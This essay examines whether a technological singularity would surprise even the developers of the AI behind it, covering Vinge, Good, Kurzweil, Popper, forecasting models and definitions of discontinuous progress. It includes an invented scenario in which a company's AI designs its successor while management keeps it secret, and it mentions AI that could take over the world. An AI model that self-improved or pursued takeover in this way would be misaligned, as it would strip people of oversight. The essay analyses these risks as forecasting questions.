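# Would a technological singularity surprise its own developers? Unpredictability, sudden progress and early warning

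## The claim and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. People who take the idea seriously expect progress after that point to be so fast, and to go in such unfamiliar directions, that the usual forecasting methods stop working. They most often discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as the route to it. The idea in its present form comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, who presented it at a NASA symposium in March 1993.

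In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the singularity's "precipitating event will likely be unexpected -- perhaps even to the researchers involved." He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge made this claim in one hedged sentence and a joke, without defending it. It matters because the people who build an AI system know what they changed and see the test results before anyone else. If the change can surprise even them, governments, rival firms and the public can hardly count on them for warning.

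### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The first person Vinge knew of who applied the word to history was the mathematician John von Neumann. After von Neumann's death in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann* (1958) a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge suspected that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only more of it. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

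The mechanism comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Its speed would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

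Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could design the machine, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells hold memory and meaning. Builders with that understanding would presumably have some idea of what they had built. Vinge added the idea that the researchers would be baffled.

Vinge kept Good's loop and offered an analogy for its speed. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through "what if" cases in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap with humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He also allowed for routes other than AI: large computer networks together with their users, very close links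 between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

In 1998 Vinge answered a group of commentators and reduced his idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some more years, and its existence would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. Neither point is about suddenness or surprise. In the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the change would come and how fast it would go, but did not make them part of his concept and would not elaborate on them or defend them. This is a little harsh, since Vinge did give some reasons, but Hanson is right that the opinions are separate from the concept, so someone can accept that a singularity is coming and reject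 the claim that it will surprise its makers.

### Two things that might be hard to predict

Vinge wrote in 1993 that when the singularity finally happens, it "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". Readers often confuse the two. The "surprise" is about whether anyone will see the singularity coming. The "unknown" is life afterwards, because if minds far beyond ours run the world, we may be unable to predict what they will do with it.

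People may be able to predict when an event will happen but not what will follow, or the reverse. A navigator may know to the hour when the ship will leave charted waters without knowing what lies beyond them. Engineers can predict fairly well what a strong earthquake will do to a city, but seismologists cannot predict the day it will strike.

Most of the early argument concerned what would follow the singularity. Vinge noted in 1998 that his critics objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hal Finney, a participant in the email discussion, pointed out that even a butterfly has a crude working model of people, since it avoids large animals and so escapes some of the humans who would catch it. Humans might likewise correctly predict some simple things about minds far above their own. Vinge kept his intuition but granted that a more level-headed view now seemed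 more plausible to him. Asked whether people had learned more since 1993, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, answered "no" for the world after the singularity and "maybe 'yes'" for the run-up to it. Only the approach and the onset matter to whether developers would be surprised.

### An expected era and an unexpected trigger

Vinge expected the singularity within a specific period, although his 1993 sentence could easily be read to mean that it would come out of the blue. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, always some years away. Vinge repeated the claim in 2008 and 2010, and the window has four years left.

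He also listed symptoms that people should see on the way to a singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster; he thought the lead time had already dropped from decades to about eighteen months. In 1998 he added that the most effective research groups would no longer run short of scientists and engineers.

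There would also be signs if the singularity were not coming. If the brain's hardware turned out to be far more powerful than most people supposed, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design of each new generation of chips. By 1998 he worried more about software. A program's effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of the computer's power, so that each tenfold gain in hardware brought the same small improvement. Large software projects would then keep failing, and the singularity would never come.

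Some of these signs are easier to measure than others. Statisticians can count unemployment, though they may argue for years about its cause. The speed at which ideas spread is much vaguer, and Vinge admitted that his impression of it might come from his own imagination fading with age. A twenty-five-year window also gives little warning to people already inside it. But taken together, the dates and symptoms amount to a claim that people will be able to see the era coming, though nobody can identify beforehand the experiment that will set it off. Vinge compared this to an avalanche: "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." A ski patrol can measure the snow on a slope and close it without knowing whose footstep would have set off the slide.

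Vinge did not explain in 1993 why the trigger would be hidden from the researchers themselves, but what he wrote about hardware suggests a reason. He expected the software for a mind to take many false starts and much experimentation, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, the hardware will already be more than sufficient when a group finds a working design, and the group will get the whole benefit at once. Its earlier designs will have given no warning because they did very little. This argument holds only if a nearly right design is nearly worthless. If partly right designs produce somewhat intelligent machines, the researchers will have been looking at such machines for years.

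### Hard and soft takeoff

Writers on the subject use "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) applied the word to the whole transition through the singularity and distinguished two speeds. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors".

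Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one, which would begin more like a natural disaster than a social change and would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning. He suggested that a hard takeoff might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that its creators had not fully intended, or at the frantic end of an arms race. He thought it plausible, even likely. However, he listed two works of non-fiction and a novel for the soft takeoff, and only a science-fiction story, Greg Bear's "Blood Music", for the hard one.

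Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff also combines speed with the absence of warning, though either can occur without the other. A 100-hour transition could follow ten years of plain warnings, and a slow one could begin unnoticed. Vinge knew this. In 1998 he wrote that the enhancement of human intelligence by computers "can sneak up on us" from research that did not look relevant. He also recalled that when he spoke at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member said that one gentle version of the singularity, in which humanity and its machines together form a superhuman being, had happened centuries ago.

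Vinge gave his fullest picture of the trigger in 2008, in the closing essay of *The Singularity*, a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gizmodo quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. He thought a hard takeoff would probably come from deliberate research, perhaps by a group exploring the range of settings that its general theory allows. One of the group's experiments "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world within hours. These researchers know more about what they are doing than those in his 1993 account. They are searching for the trigger, and their theory tells them roughly where to look, but they can't know which run will succeed until it does.

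He gave two grounds for taking this seriously. One was the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in January 2003. The other was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Both are evidence about speed, but weak evidence that developers would be surprised. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, so the danger was public knowledge before the worm existed. No animal was trying to build a human, so the second case has no equivalent of the developers.

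Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who wrote for the same issue, expected machines to grow more intelligent generation by generation, under the usual economic pressures, with no sudden "big bang". He wrote that "the singularity will be a period, not an event". If he is right, there would be no single trigger to surprise developers.

### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Vinge listed under soft takeoff, is the best-known advocate of the singularity to predict a date for it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computation a thousand dollars had bought over the twentieth century, found steady exponential growth through several changes of hardware, and extrapolated the curve. He predicted the singularity for 2045, when, by his extrapolation, the machine intelligence created that year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence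 at the time he wrote.

Kurzweil's method dates the singularity to when a curve crosses a level he chose, not to a precipitating event. A different level would move the date by some years. Anyone who trusts the curve, including developers, can watch the crossing approach, but the curve may not be reliable. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually levels off, but expects present trends to continue almost unabated until they reach the limits of physics. Aaronson was much less confident that human folly would not disrupt them before then. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, thought the whole extrapolation from exponential growth to a singularity was mistaken.

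Vinge partly agreed with Nordmann. "Using trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment," he wrote in the Spectrum essay, though he thought that trends could at least show a singularity to be possible. His own window of 2005 to 2030 rested largely on the same hardware curve. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had combined an estimate of the brain's raw computing power with the rate at which computers were improving, and projected that hardware fit for roughly human-level performance would exist by 2010. In 2010 Vinge judged the hardware to be on track, but human-level AI had not arrived. The curve had been a fair guide to when the hardware would exist, but not to when anyone would discover what to run on it, and the surprise Vinge described would have to come from that discovery.

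### The scene in today's terms

Vinge's researchers adjust settings and see what happens, which is closer to how developers now build AI than Good's picture of design based on understanding. Most leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. In a training run, computers show the network many examples, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process, often for weeks on thousands of chips. Developers choose the size of the network, the data and the amount of computation, but they learn what the finished system can do by testing it.

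In 1998 Vinge called a shift of this kind the "striking and important symptom" to look for. If engineers kept building very large systems by strict, deterministic design, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, the singularity was probably on its way. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems.

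Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a trained system can do and to compare it with other systems. Vinge's scene would today be a team that changes a few settings, starts a run like many before it, and gets scores nobody on the team had predicted.

It is less clear what the scores would have to show. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can. Brooks proposed in 2008 that any true AGI would need at least the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He guessed that achieving all four might take ten years or a hundred. Those abilities can arrive years apart, so a developer could be surprised by one or several of them and still not be surprised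 by AGI.

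## What it means to be surprised, and when surprise cannot be avoided

Vinge did not spell out what his researchers would fail to expect. There are at least five candidates:

- the date, if the system comes years before or after they thought it would;
- the trigger, meaning the particular experiment that produces it;
- the ability, if the finished system can do things they did not think it could;
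- the speed, if events afterwards move much faster than they had assumed;
- the existence of the system, if they learn that someone finished it months ago.

Any of these can happen without the others. A team might correctly predict the year a decisive system arrives, but get it from an experiment that everyone on the team considered routine. Another team might know which experiment matters, because it is ten times larger than any before it, and still misjudge what the result can do.

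The answer also depends on whose expectations we mean. Researchers elsewhere in the field see only the test results that the developers choose to publish, and the public gets the story from the news. Outsiders are therefore the most likely to be surprised by something that already exists, as most of the world was when it learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Developers can be surprised in this way too, if a rival got there first or if their own finished system has an ability they have not yet tested for. If somebody already knows, an announcement would be enough to tell everyone else, but nobody can announce the result of an experiment that has not been run.

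In an invented case, a company starts its ninth large training run in March. The staff expect a somewhat better version of the previous system. Most of them also think that AI able to take over their own research will come within about five years, though they are unsure of the year. The run ends in May. In June the testers find that the new system improves the company's training software better than any engineer there. The managers put it to work and tell nobody outside. By August it has designed a successor, and the company does as much research each month as it used to do in a year. A newspaper reports all this in September. Most researchers elsewhere had expected such a system in ten to twenty years and from a different company. Most of the public had assumed it was science fiction.

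| Surprise at | The public | The rest of the field | The developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the date | large | large | small, since they expected it within five years |
| the trigger | none, since people had no view about it | some, since they expected another company | large, since the ninth run looked like the eighth |
| the ability | large, in September | large, in September | large, in June |
| the speed | large, after the fact | large, after the fact | large, as it happens |
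| the existence of the system | four months late | four months late | one month late |

Vinge's sentence is true of these developers. The triggering event was unexpected, and they could fairly protest that they had only been making a slightly better version of the last system. But they had expected such a system within five years, and it arrived in that time, so they were not completely surprised. Outsiders were worse off, partly because of the company's secrecy. If the managers had published the test results in June, outsiders would have learned of the system three months sooner and could have watched the summer's events as they happened, though the date would have surprised them just as much.

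### Wide forecasts and late ones

The less probability people put on a date, the more it surprises them. Suppose two forecasters both expect the system within ten years. The first gives every year a 10% chance. The second is more confident and gives 45% each to years four and five, which leaves 1.25% for each of the other eight years. If the system comes in year four or five, the second forecaster did better. If it comes in any other year, the second forecaster sees a 1 in 80 event, which is less likely than correctly calling six coin flips in a row. The first forecaster sees a 1 in 10 event whatever the year, which is slightly less likely than calling three.

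A forecast with a wide enough range cannot be badly wrong about the date, but it doesn't show which year to prepare for. Both of these forecasters left out "later than ten years" and "never", and they would be equally wrong if either happened.

A forecaster who is unsure about timing spreads probability widely, which puts some of it on early dates as well as late ones. In the example, the unsure forecaster gives next year a 10% chance, eight times as much as the confident one does. So it is a mistake to hear "we don't know when" as "not soon", as people often do.

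Real forecasts are spread out in this way. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, collects several. One is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI early. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, meaning he thought it as likely as not by that year. He gave a 10% chance that it would happen within a year and another 10% that it would take more than 25 years. Ord imagined a policymaker finally understanding this and replying that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen. Ord thought that was a much better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three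 and five.

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred, and he puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him later in 2026, reported that Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

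Ord also argues that most people should hold a forecast this wide, because well-informed people disagree a great deal about the date. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that the equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, and Ord thinks that belief is wrong about half the time. His argument is persuasive for outsiders but less so for developers, who may have private test results that justify a narrower range. But if they have misread those results, the narrower range exposes them to a worse surprise.

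### A die, a staircase and a set of missing ideas

Even a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities may get no warning that an event is about to happen. Whether they do depends on how the event arrives, as three simple models show.

Roll a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Call the expected number of rolls *E*. You always make at least one roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are then back where you started, so

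*E* = 1 + (19/20) × *E*, which gives *E* = 20.

The expected wait does not depend on how many rolls you have already made. After 50 failures it is still 20 rolls. Even just before the roll that comes up 1, a player who understands the game completely will correctly expect to need about twenty more. An event like this has a constant hazard, which means that its chance of happening in the next period is always the same, so the time already spent waiting gives no warning that it is near.

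The average of 20 also doesn't show how widely the game's length can vary. The game is more likely than not to end by roll 14, but about one game in ten is still going after roll 45. At any point, the game is more likely to end on the next roll than on any other single roll.

The player's predicted finishing point also keeps moving later. It is roll 20 before the game, roll 21 after one failure and roll 30 after ten. The first prediction already allowed for these delays. There was a 1 in 20 chance that the game would end on roll 1 and a 19 in 20 chance that the prediction would move to 21, and the average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20. So Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts always put the great event some years away does not by itself show that they were bad forecasters. People would have heard the same thing whether the event had a constant hazard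 or was never coming.

Now suppose the job consists of twenty known steps that take about a month each. The expected wait at the start is again 20, this time in months. It falls to eight months after twelve steps and to one month after nineteen. The predicted date stays about the same, and the uncertainty around it shrinks.

Anyone who knows how many steps there are gets plenty of notice, even if nobody can predict when any single step will finish. Suppose that each step takes a month on average and has a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of finishing it on a given day stays the same however long people have already worked on it. Quick steps and slow steps partly cancel out. The typical error in predicting the total remaining time (its standard deviation) is about four and a half months at the start, and it falls to two months when four steps remain.

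In the last model, the field finds one important new idea a year, but nobody knows how many are still missing. Each new idea has a 1 in 5 chance of being the last one needed, so the expected wait is five years. After each breakthrough that turns out not to be the last, the expected wait is still five years.

The odds for the next idea are still 1 in 5, even though the field has one idea fewer to find and its systems may be visibly better. Nobody knew how many ideas were missing in the first place, and the breakthrough doesn't show how many are left. The forecast is therefore the same as for a five-sided die rolled once a year, although the progress comes from hard work. Only evidence about how many ideas remain could change it.

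The expected wait stays at five years only because the odds stay at 1 in 5. If the number of missing ideas were instead anywhere from one to nine, with each number equally likely, the expected wait would still start at five years. But if the end had not come after four breakthroughs, the expected wait would be three years, and after eight it would be one year. An upper limit on the number of missing ideas brings back part of the staircase's countdown.

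Breakthroughs can also make the goal look further away. Suppose one breakthrough arrives each year, and a forecaster finds two views equally plausible. In the optimistic view, each breakthrough has a 1 in 2 chance of being the last one needed, and in the pessimistic view the chance is 1 in 20. The forecaster's expected wait is 11 years. If the job is still unfinished after five breakthroughs, the optimistic view looks very unlikely and the expected wait has grown to about 19 years.

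### Which model fits AI

If the steps are known, a good forecast's predicted date should stay the same as time passes, whereas under the constant-hazard model it should move a year later for each year that passes. Published forecasts about AI have followed neither pattern.

On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five in only five years, according to figures Ord cites in his Forethought essay. If the predicted date had stayed the same, that drop would have taken 45 years. Kokotajlo's predicted dates moved later between 2023 and early 2026, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects a longer wait, moved earlier.

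Kokotajlo's forecast then reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, only three months after the group published its forecasting model. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November 2026, everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

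The forecasters were changing their minds about the model itself, meaning how many steps there are or how many sides the die has. A forecast that was only counting down or standing still would not move by more than a year in three months.

Part of AI progress is steady enough to extrapolate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project originally forecast the arrival of its Automated Coder from measurements of "coding time horizon" by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When time horizons grow steadily, anyone can estimate when they will reach a week or a month. It is much harder to say what time horizon an AI system needs before a company would give up its engineers for it, so the forecasters have to make a judgement.

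Ord doubts that progress will stay regular. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the first of his fourteen common errors is "Assuming AI research is just hill-climbing". Hill-climbing means improving something through small changes and keeping each one that helps. If AI research consisted only of this, and if it led all the way to AGI, developers could see themselves getting closer. If small changes can take the field only part of the way, it will need ideas that nobody has had yet, and its forecasts will behave like those in the model of missing ideas.

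Forecasters disagree about how much they will learn before the event. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the change arrives. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the group's uncertainty about automated coding. The reply was that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily widen. If the expected date moved later, the probability would spread over more years.

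The two positions are more similar than they look. Even the die player's uncertainty falls on average with each roll, because the game may end. The models differ in the years when the game continues, since the die player learns nothing from them while a builder on a staircase learns a lot.

The number of rolls per year can also change. If companies double their spending on chips and researchers, they can try more ideas in a year. A game with an expected 20 rolls left lasts 20 months on average at one roll a month, and five months at four rolls a month. Even a pure die game would therefore look something like a countdown while investment is growing quickly, and the expected wait would stop shrinking when the growth stopped. The reply on the AI Futures Project's blog gives slower growth in chips and labour later as one reason its uncertainty would widen if the date slipped.

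For a single measured ability, such as a coding score, the staircase is probably the better model, and developers should get reasonable notice. For a system that can take over AI research as a whole, the evidence suggests something in between. Developers can see the measured abilities rising but don't know what else, if anything, is missing. They would probably get some warning, though less than a smooth curve on a chart would imply.

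### Popper on predicting what we will know

The model of missing ideas assumes that nobody can list the ideas in advance. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was a matter of logic. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked theories, including Marx's, that claim to predict the future from laws of historical development. His argument, as quoted in the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history, and a science of history that does so is impossible.

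Popper's argument relied mainly on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of what was known in 1957. Similarly, a researcher who could write down the idea AI still lacks would already have it, and could start using it today.

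McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the point with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus reasoned from the best science of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

Popper admitted that this short argument was not a proof, but said that he had one. He published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, where he argued that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tried to predict its own answer would have to finish the calculation before it had finished it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its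 own future states of knowledge. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought the point about calculators was reasonable.

Popper's proof is about predicting oneself, but developers who forecast what a training run will produce are predicting a machine. The proof therefore doesn't show that they must fail, and if the machine surprises them, there must be another cause.

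Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that even the short argument is empty, because Popper defined future knowledge as knowledge that we do not have now. It follows that we do not have it now, but not that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. That is true, but the exam may contain no such questions.

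I think this objection is logically right, and it matters for AI. Suppose developers already have every idea they need, and only more chips, data and time separate them from the decisive system. Then Popper's argument does not stop them from predicting the date, because there is no missing idea for it to apply to. Whether any ideas are missing is a factual question about AI. The Mises Wire article would still bet that unknown discoveries will shape history, because they always have, and most people would probably make the same bet about AI.

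Even when the ideas needed to build a technology are missing, Popper's argument allows useful forecasts of what it will do. The same article mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that computers will be ten times faster in some future year without knowing which chip designs will make them so. Moravec made this kind of forecast for the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project makes it for coding, and developers make it when they use scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a neural network's average error to its size and training.

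Such forecasts work because they add up many discoveries. An insurer can predict fairly well how many houses in a country will burn down next year without knowing which ones. If progress on some measure comes from hundreds of small improvements a year, the total can be steady even though nobody could have predicted any one of them. Such a forecast is much less reliable when the next stretch of progress depends on one large idea, because there is nothing to average over.

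Popper did not rule out every social prediction. He allowed, for example, that economists can predict certain developments under certain conditions. He was more suspicious of trends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he did not deny that trends exist or that watching them can be useful. But a trend depends on the conditions that produced it, and it can stop or reverse when they change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself.

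A forecaster who extends a curve of AI performance assumes that discoveries will keep arriving at about the same rate. Malthus wrongly assumed that farming would not improve nearly enough to keep up with population growth. Both forecasts depend on the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody could predict scientifically, though the trend forecaster at least has a record of past discoveries to go on.

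A forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough points out that when Marx published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, capitalists could read it and fix some of them. If enough people believe a forecast that AI will soon take over AI research, governments or developers may decide to slow down, and the predicted date will then be wrong partly because people believed it.

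## From "hard to foresee" to "sudden": the argument premise by premise

Many people go straight from Vinge's claim that the singularity will be unexpected to the claim that it will be sudden. If even the experts won't see it coming, they reason, it must arrive all at once. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The people closest to a great technical change usually do not see it coming.
2. If the change had built up gradually, they would have seen it coming.
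3. So great technical changes usually come as jumps.
4. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will be a great technical change.

Therefore transformative AI will probably come as a jump.

This argument is a reconstruction. Neither Vinge nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, set it out this way. Both had separate reasons for expecting rapid progress. Vinge relied on how much faster than people a machine could think. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI able to rewrite its own ways of thinking would either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively, because steady progress would require the gains to shrink at exactly the right rate. He also pointed to human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain enormously changed what the species could do. These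 arguments could be right even if the unpredictability argument is wrong.

Surprise is easily confused with suddenness. *Takeoff*, part of an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, first separates the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether abilities improve smoothly or in jumps. It then suggests thinking of continuity as "a measure of 'surprise'". A commenter on *continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treated continuity as a question of whether AI's competence will surprise us.

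Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is a claim about history, which we can grant for now, but premise 2 is the weak point.

"See it coming" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Premise 1 is easiest to believe about dates, since few people predict the right year. Premise 2 is easiest to believe about abilities. A team whose system improves a little every month will not be astonished by what it can do in December, but the team may have no idea what year a system will be able to replace them. If premise 1 is about dates and premise 2 is about abilities, no conclusion follows from them.

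### Gradual changes that nobody foresees

The field with an unknown number of missing ideas is a counterexample to premise 2, because its systems can improve every year without the expected wait getting shorter.

People can also have the evidence and misread it. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had gradually fallen by about a third over roughly a decade. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists had not yet reported them as real.

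Slow change can even be harder to notice than fast change, because people get used to each improvement and judge the next one against it. Suppose the time an AI assistant saves a researcher each day grows by ten minutes every month. After two years it saves four hours a day, half the working day, though no single month will have stood out.

Sometimes each person sees only part of the change. Suppose that in one year a company's purchasing team buys 25% more chips, its engineers get 25% more computation out of each chip, and its researchers find training methods that get 25% more out of the same computation. Each team sees a modest gain, but the combined gain is 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, which is nearly a doubling. A chief scientist who multiplied the three numbers would see the change coming, though most of the staff would not.

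Premise 2 is weakest when a trend rises steadily towards an important level and nobody knows how high that level is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* They accept that extending a steady trend by another year or two often works, but the trend doesn't show which level will matter in the world. Coding time horizons have this problem.

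Early aircraft make a useful comparison because everyone knew the threshold they had to reach. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how planes grew faster and flew further from 1903 onwards without changing the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Daily Mail had offered a prize for the crossing years before. AI developers are more like engineers who can plot the range of their planes every year but don't know the width of the ocean, so they can't tell whether they need to fly 500 miles or 5,000.

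A defender of the argument could correctly reply that the Atlantic record jumped even though the planes were improving smoothly. Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on what counts as a jump.

### What counts as a jump

The most careful definition comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Grace helped to lead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation" and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

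Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention takes it to 800, which the trend would not have reached for another 95 years, this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is 100 or more. It calls one robust if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a plain departure from it.

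Whether progress counts as sudden depends on the trend it is compared with. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times if the analyst fits straight lines or exponential curves, as AI Impacts usually does. It never did so if the analyst fits a hyperbola, a curve that grows at an ever-faster rate and approaches infinity at a definite date. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

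*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, deals separately with measures that start at zero. Its example is a brand of scooter. The number of these scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress in one step. If such cases counted, the unpredictability argument would succeed too easily, because the number of AGIs will also go from zero to one some day, however slowly the abilities build up.

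The comparison also has to be between finished systems. In a comment in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace explained that "discontinuity" usually meant one system doing much better than a previous system. A neural network starts training with no skills and may pick one up abruptly halfway through, but if the finished network is only slightly better than last year's, the field has still progressed smoothly.

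### Breaks, steep trends and short times

"Sudden" can mean at least three things:

- a break in the trend, when progress departs sharply from its own past curve;
- a steep trend, when progress is fast, whether or not it has always been fast;
- a short clock time, when few days or weeks pass between the first clear sign of a change and the point where it is too late to respond.

In March 2020, COVID-19 cases in many countries doubled about every three days, a rate that multiplies cases by about a thousand in a month. Growth was fast, but it did not break from its trend. In the example of the 95-year discontinuity, the break was enormous, but the change could have taken as long as five years. Even a gentle trend can leave little time. If a measure rises by 5% a year and is 1% below the level that matters, it will reach that level in about ten weeks.

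Now suppose that a jump is a departure from extrapolation, as AI Impacts defines it, and that an "unforeseen" change is one that people missed when they extended the trend. Then premise 2 is true almost by definition, because "the change was unforeseen" and "the change was a jump" mean nearly the same thing, and premise 3 follows. But the conclusion now means only that transformative AI will probably come well ahead of its past trend. The transition could still take five years, so the argument doesn't establish a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense, which lasts less than 100 hours.

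An intelligence explosion could be short, but AI Impacts points out that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. Even so, people living through it would hardly notice the difference if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough.

Smoothness and predictability are also different things, as the LessWrong post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* illustrates with simple curves. A function that rises in regular steps changes only in jumps, yet anyone who has seen a few of them can predict the next. An S-shaped curve is smooth, but its early part gives little clue to where it will level off. Suppose two S-curves both start at 1 and at first roughly double each year, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 10,000. After three years they stand at about 7.5 and 8.0, too close for an observer with slightly noisy data to tell apart.

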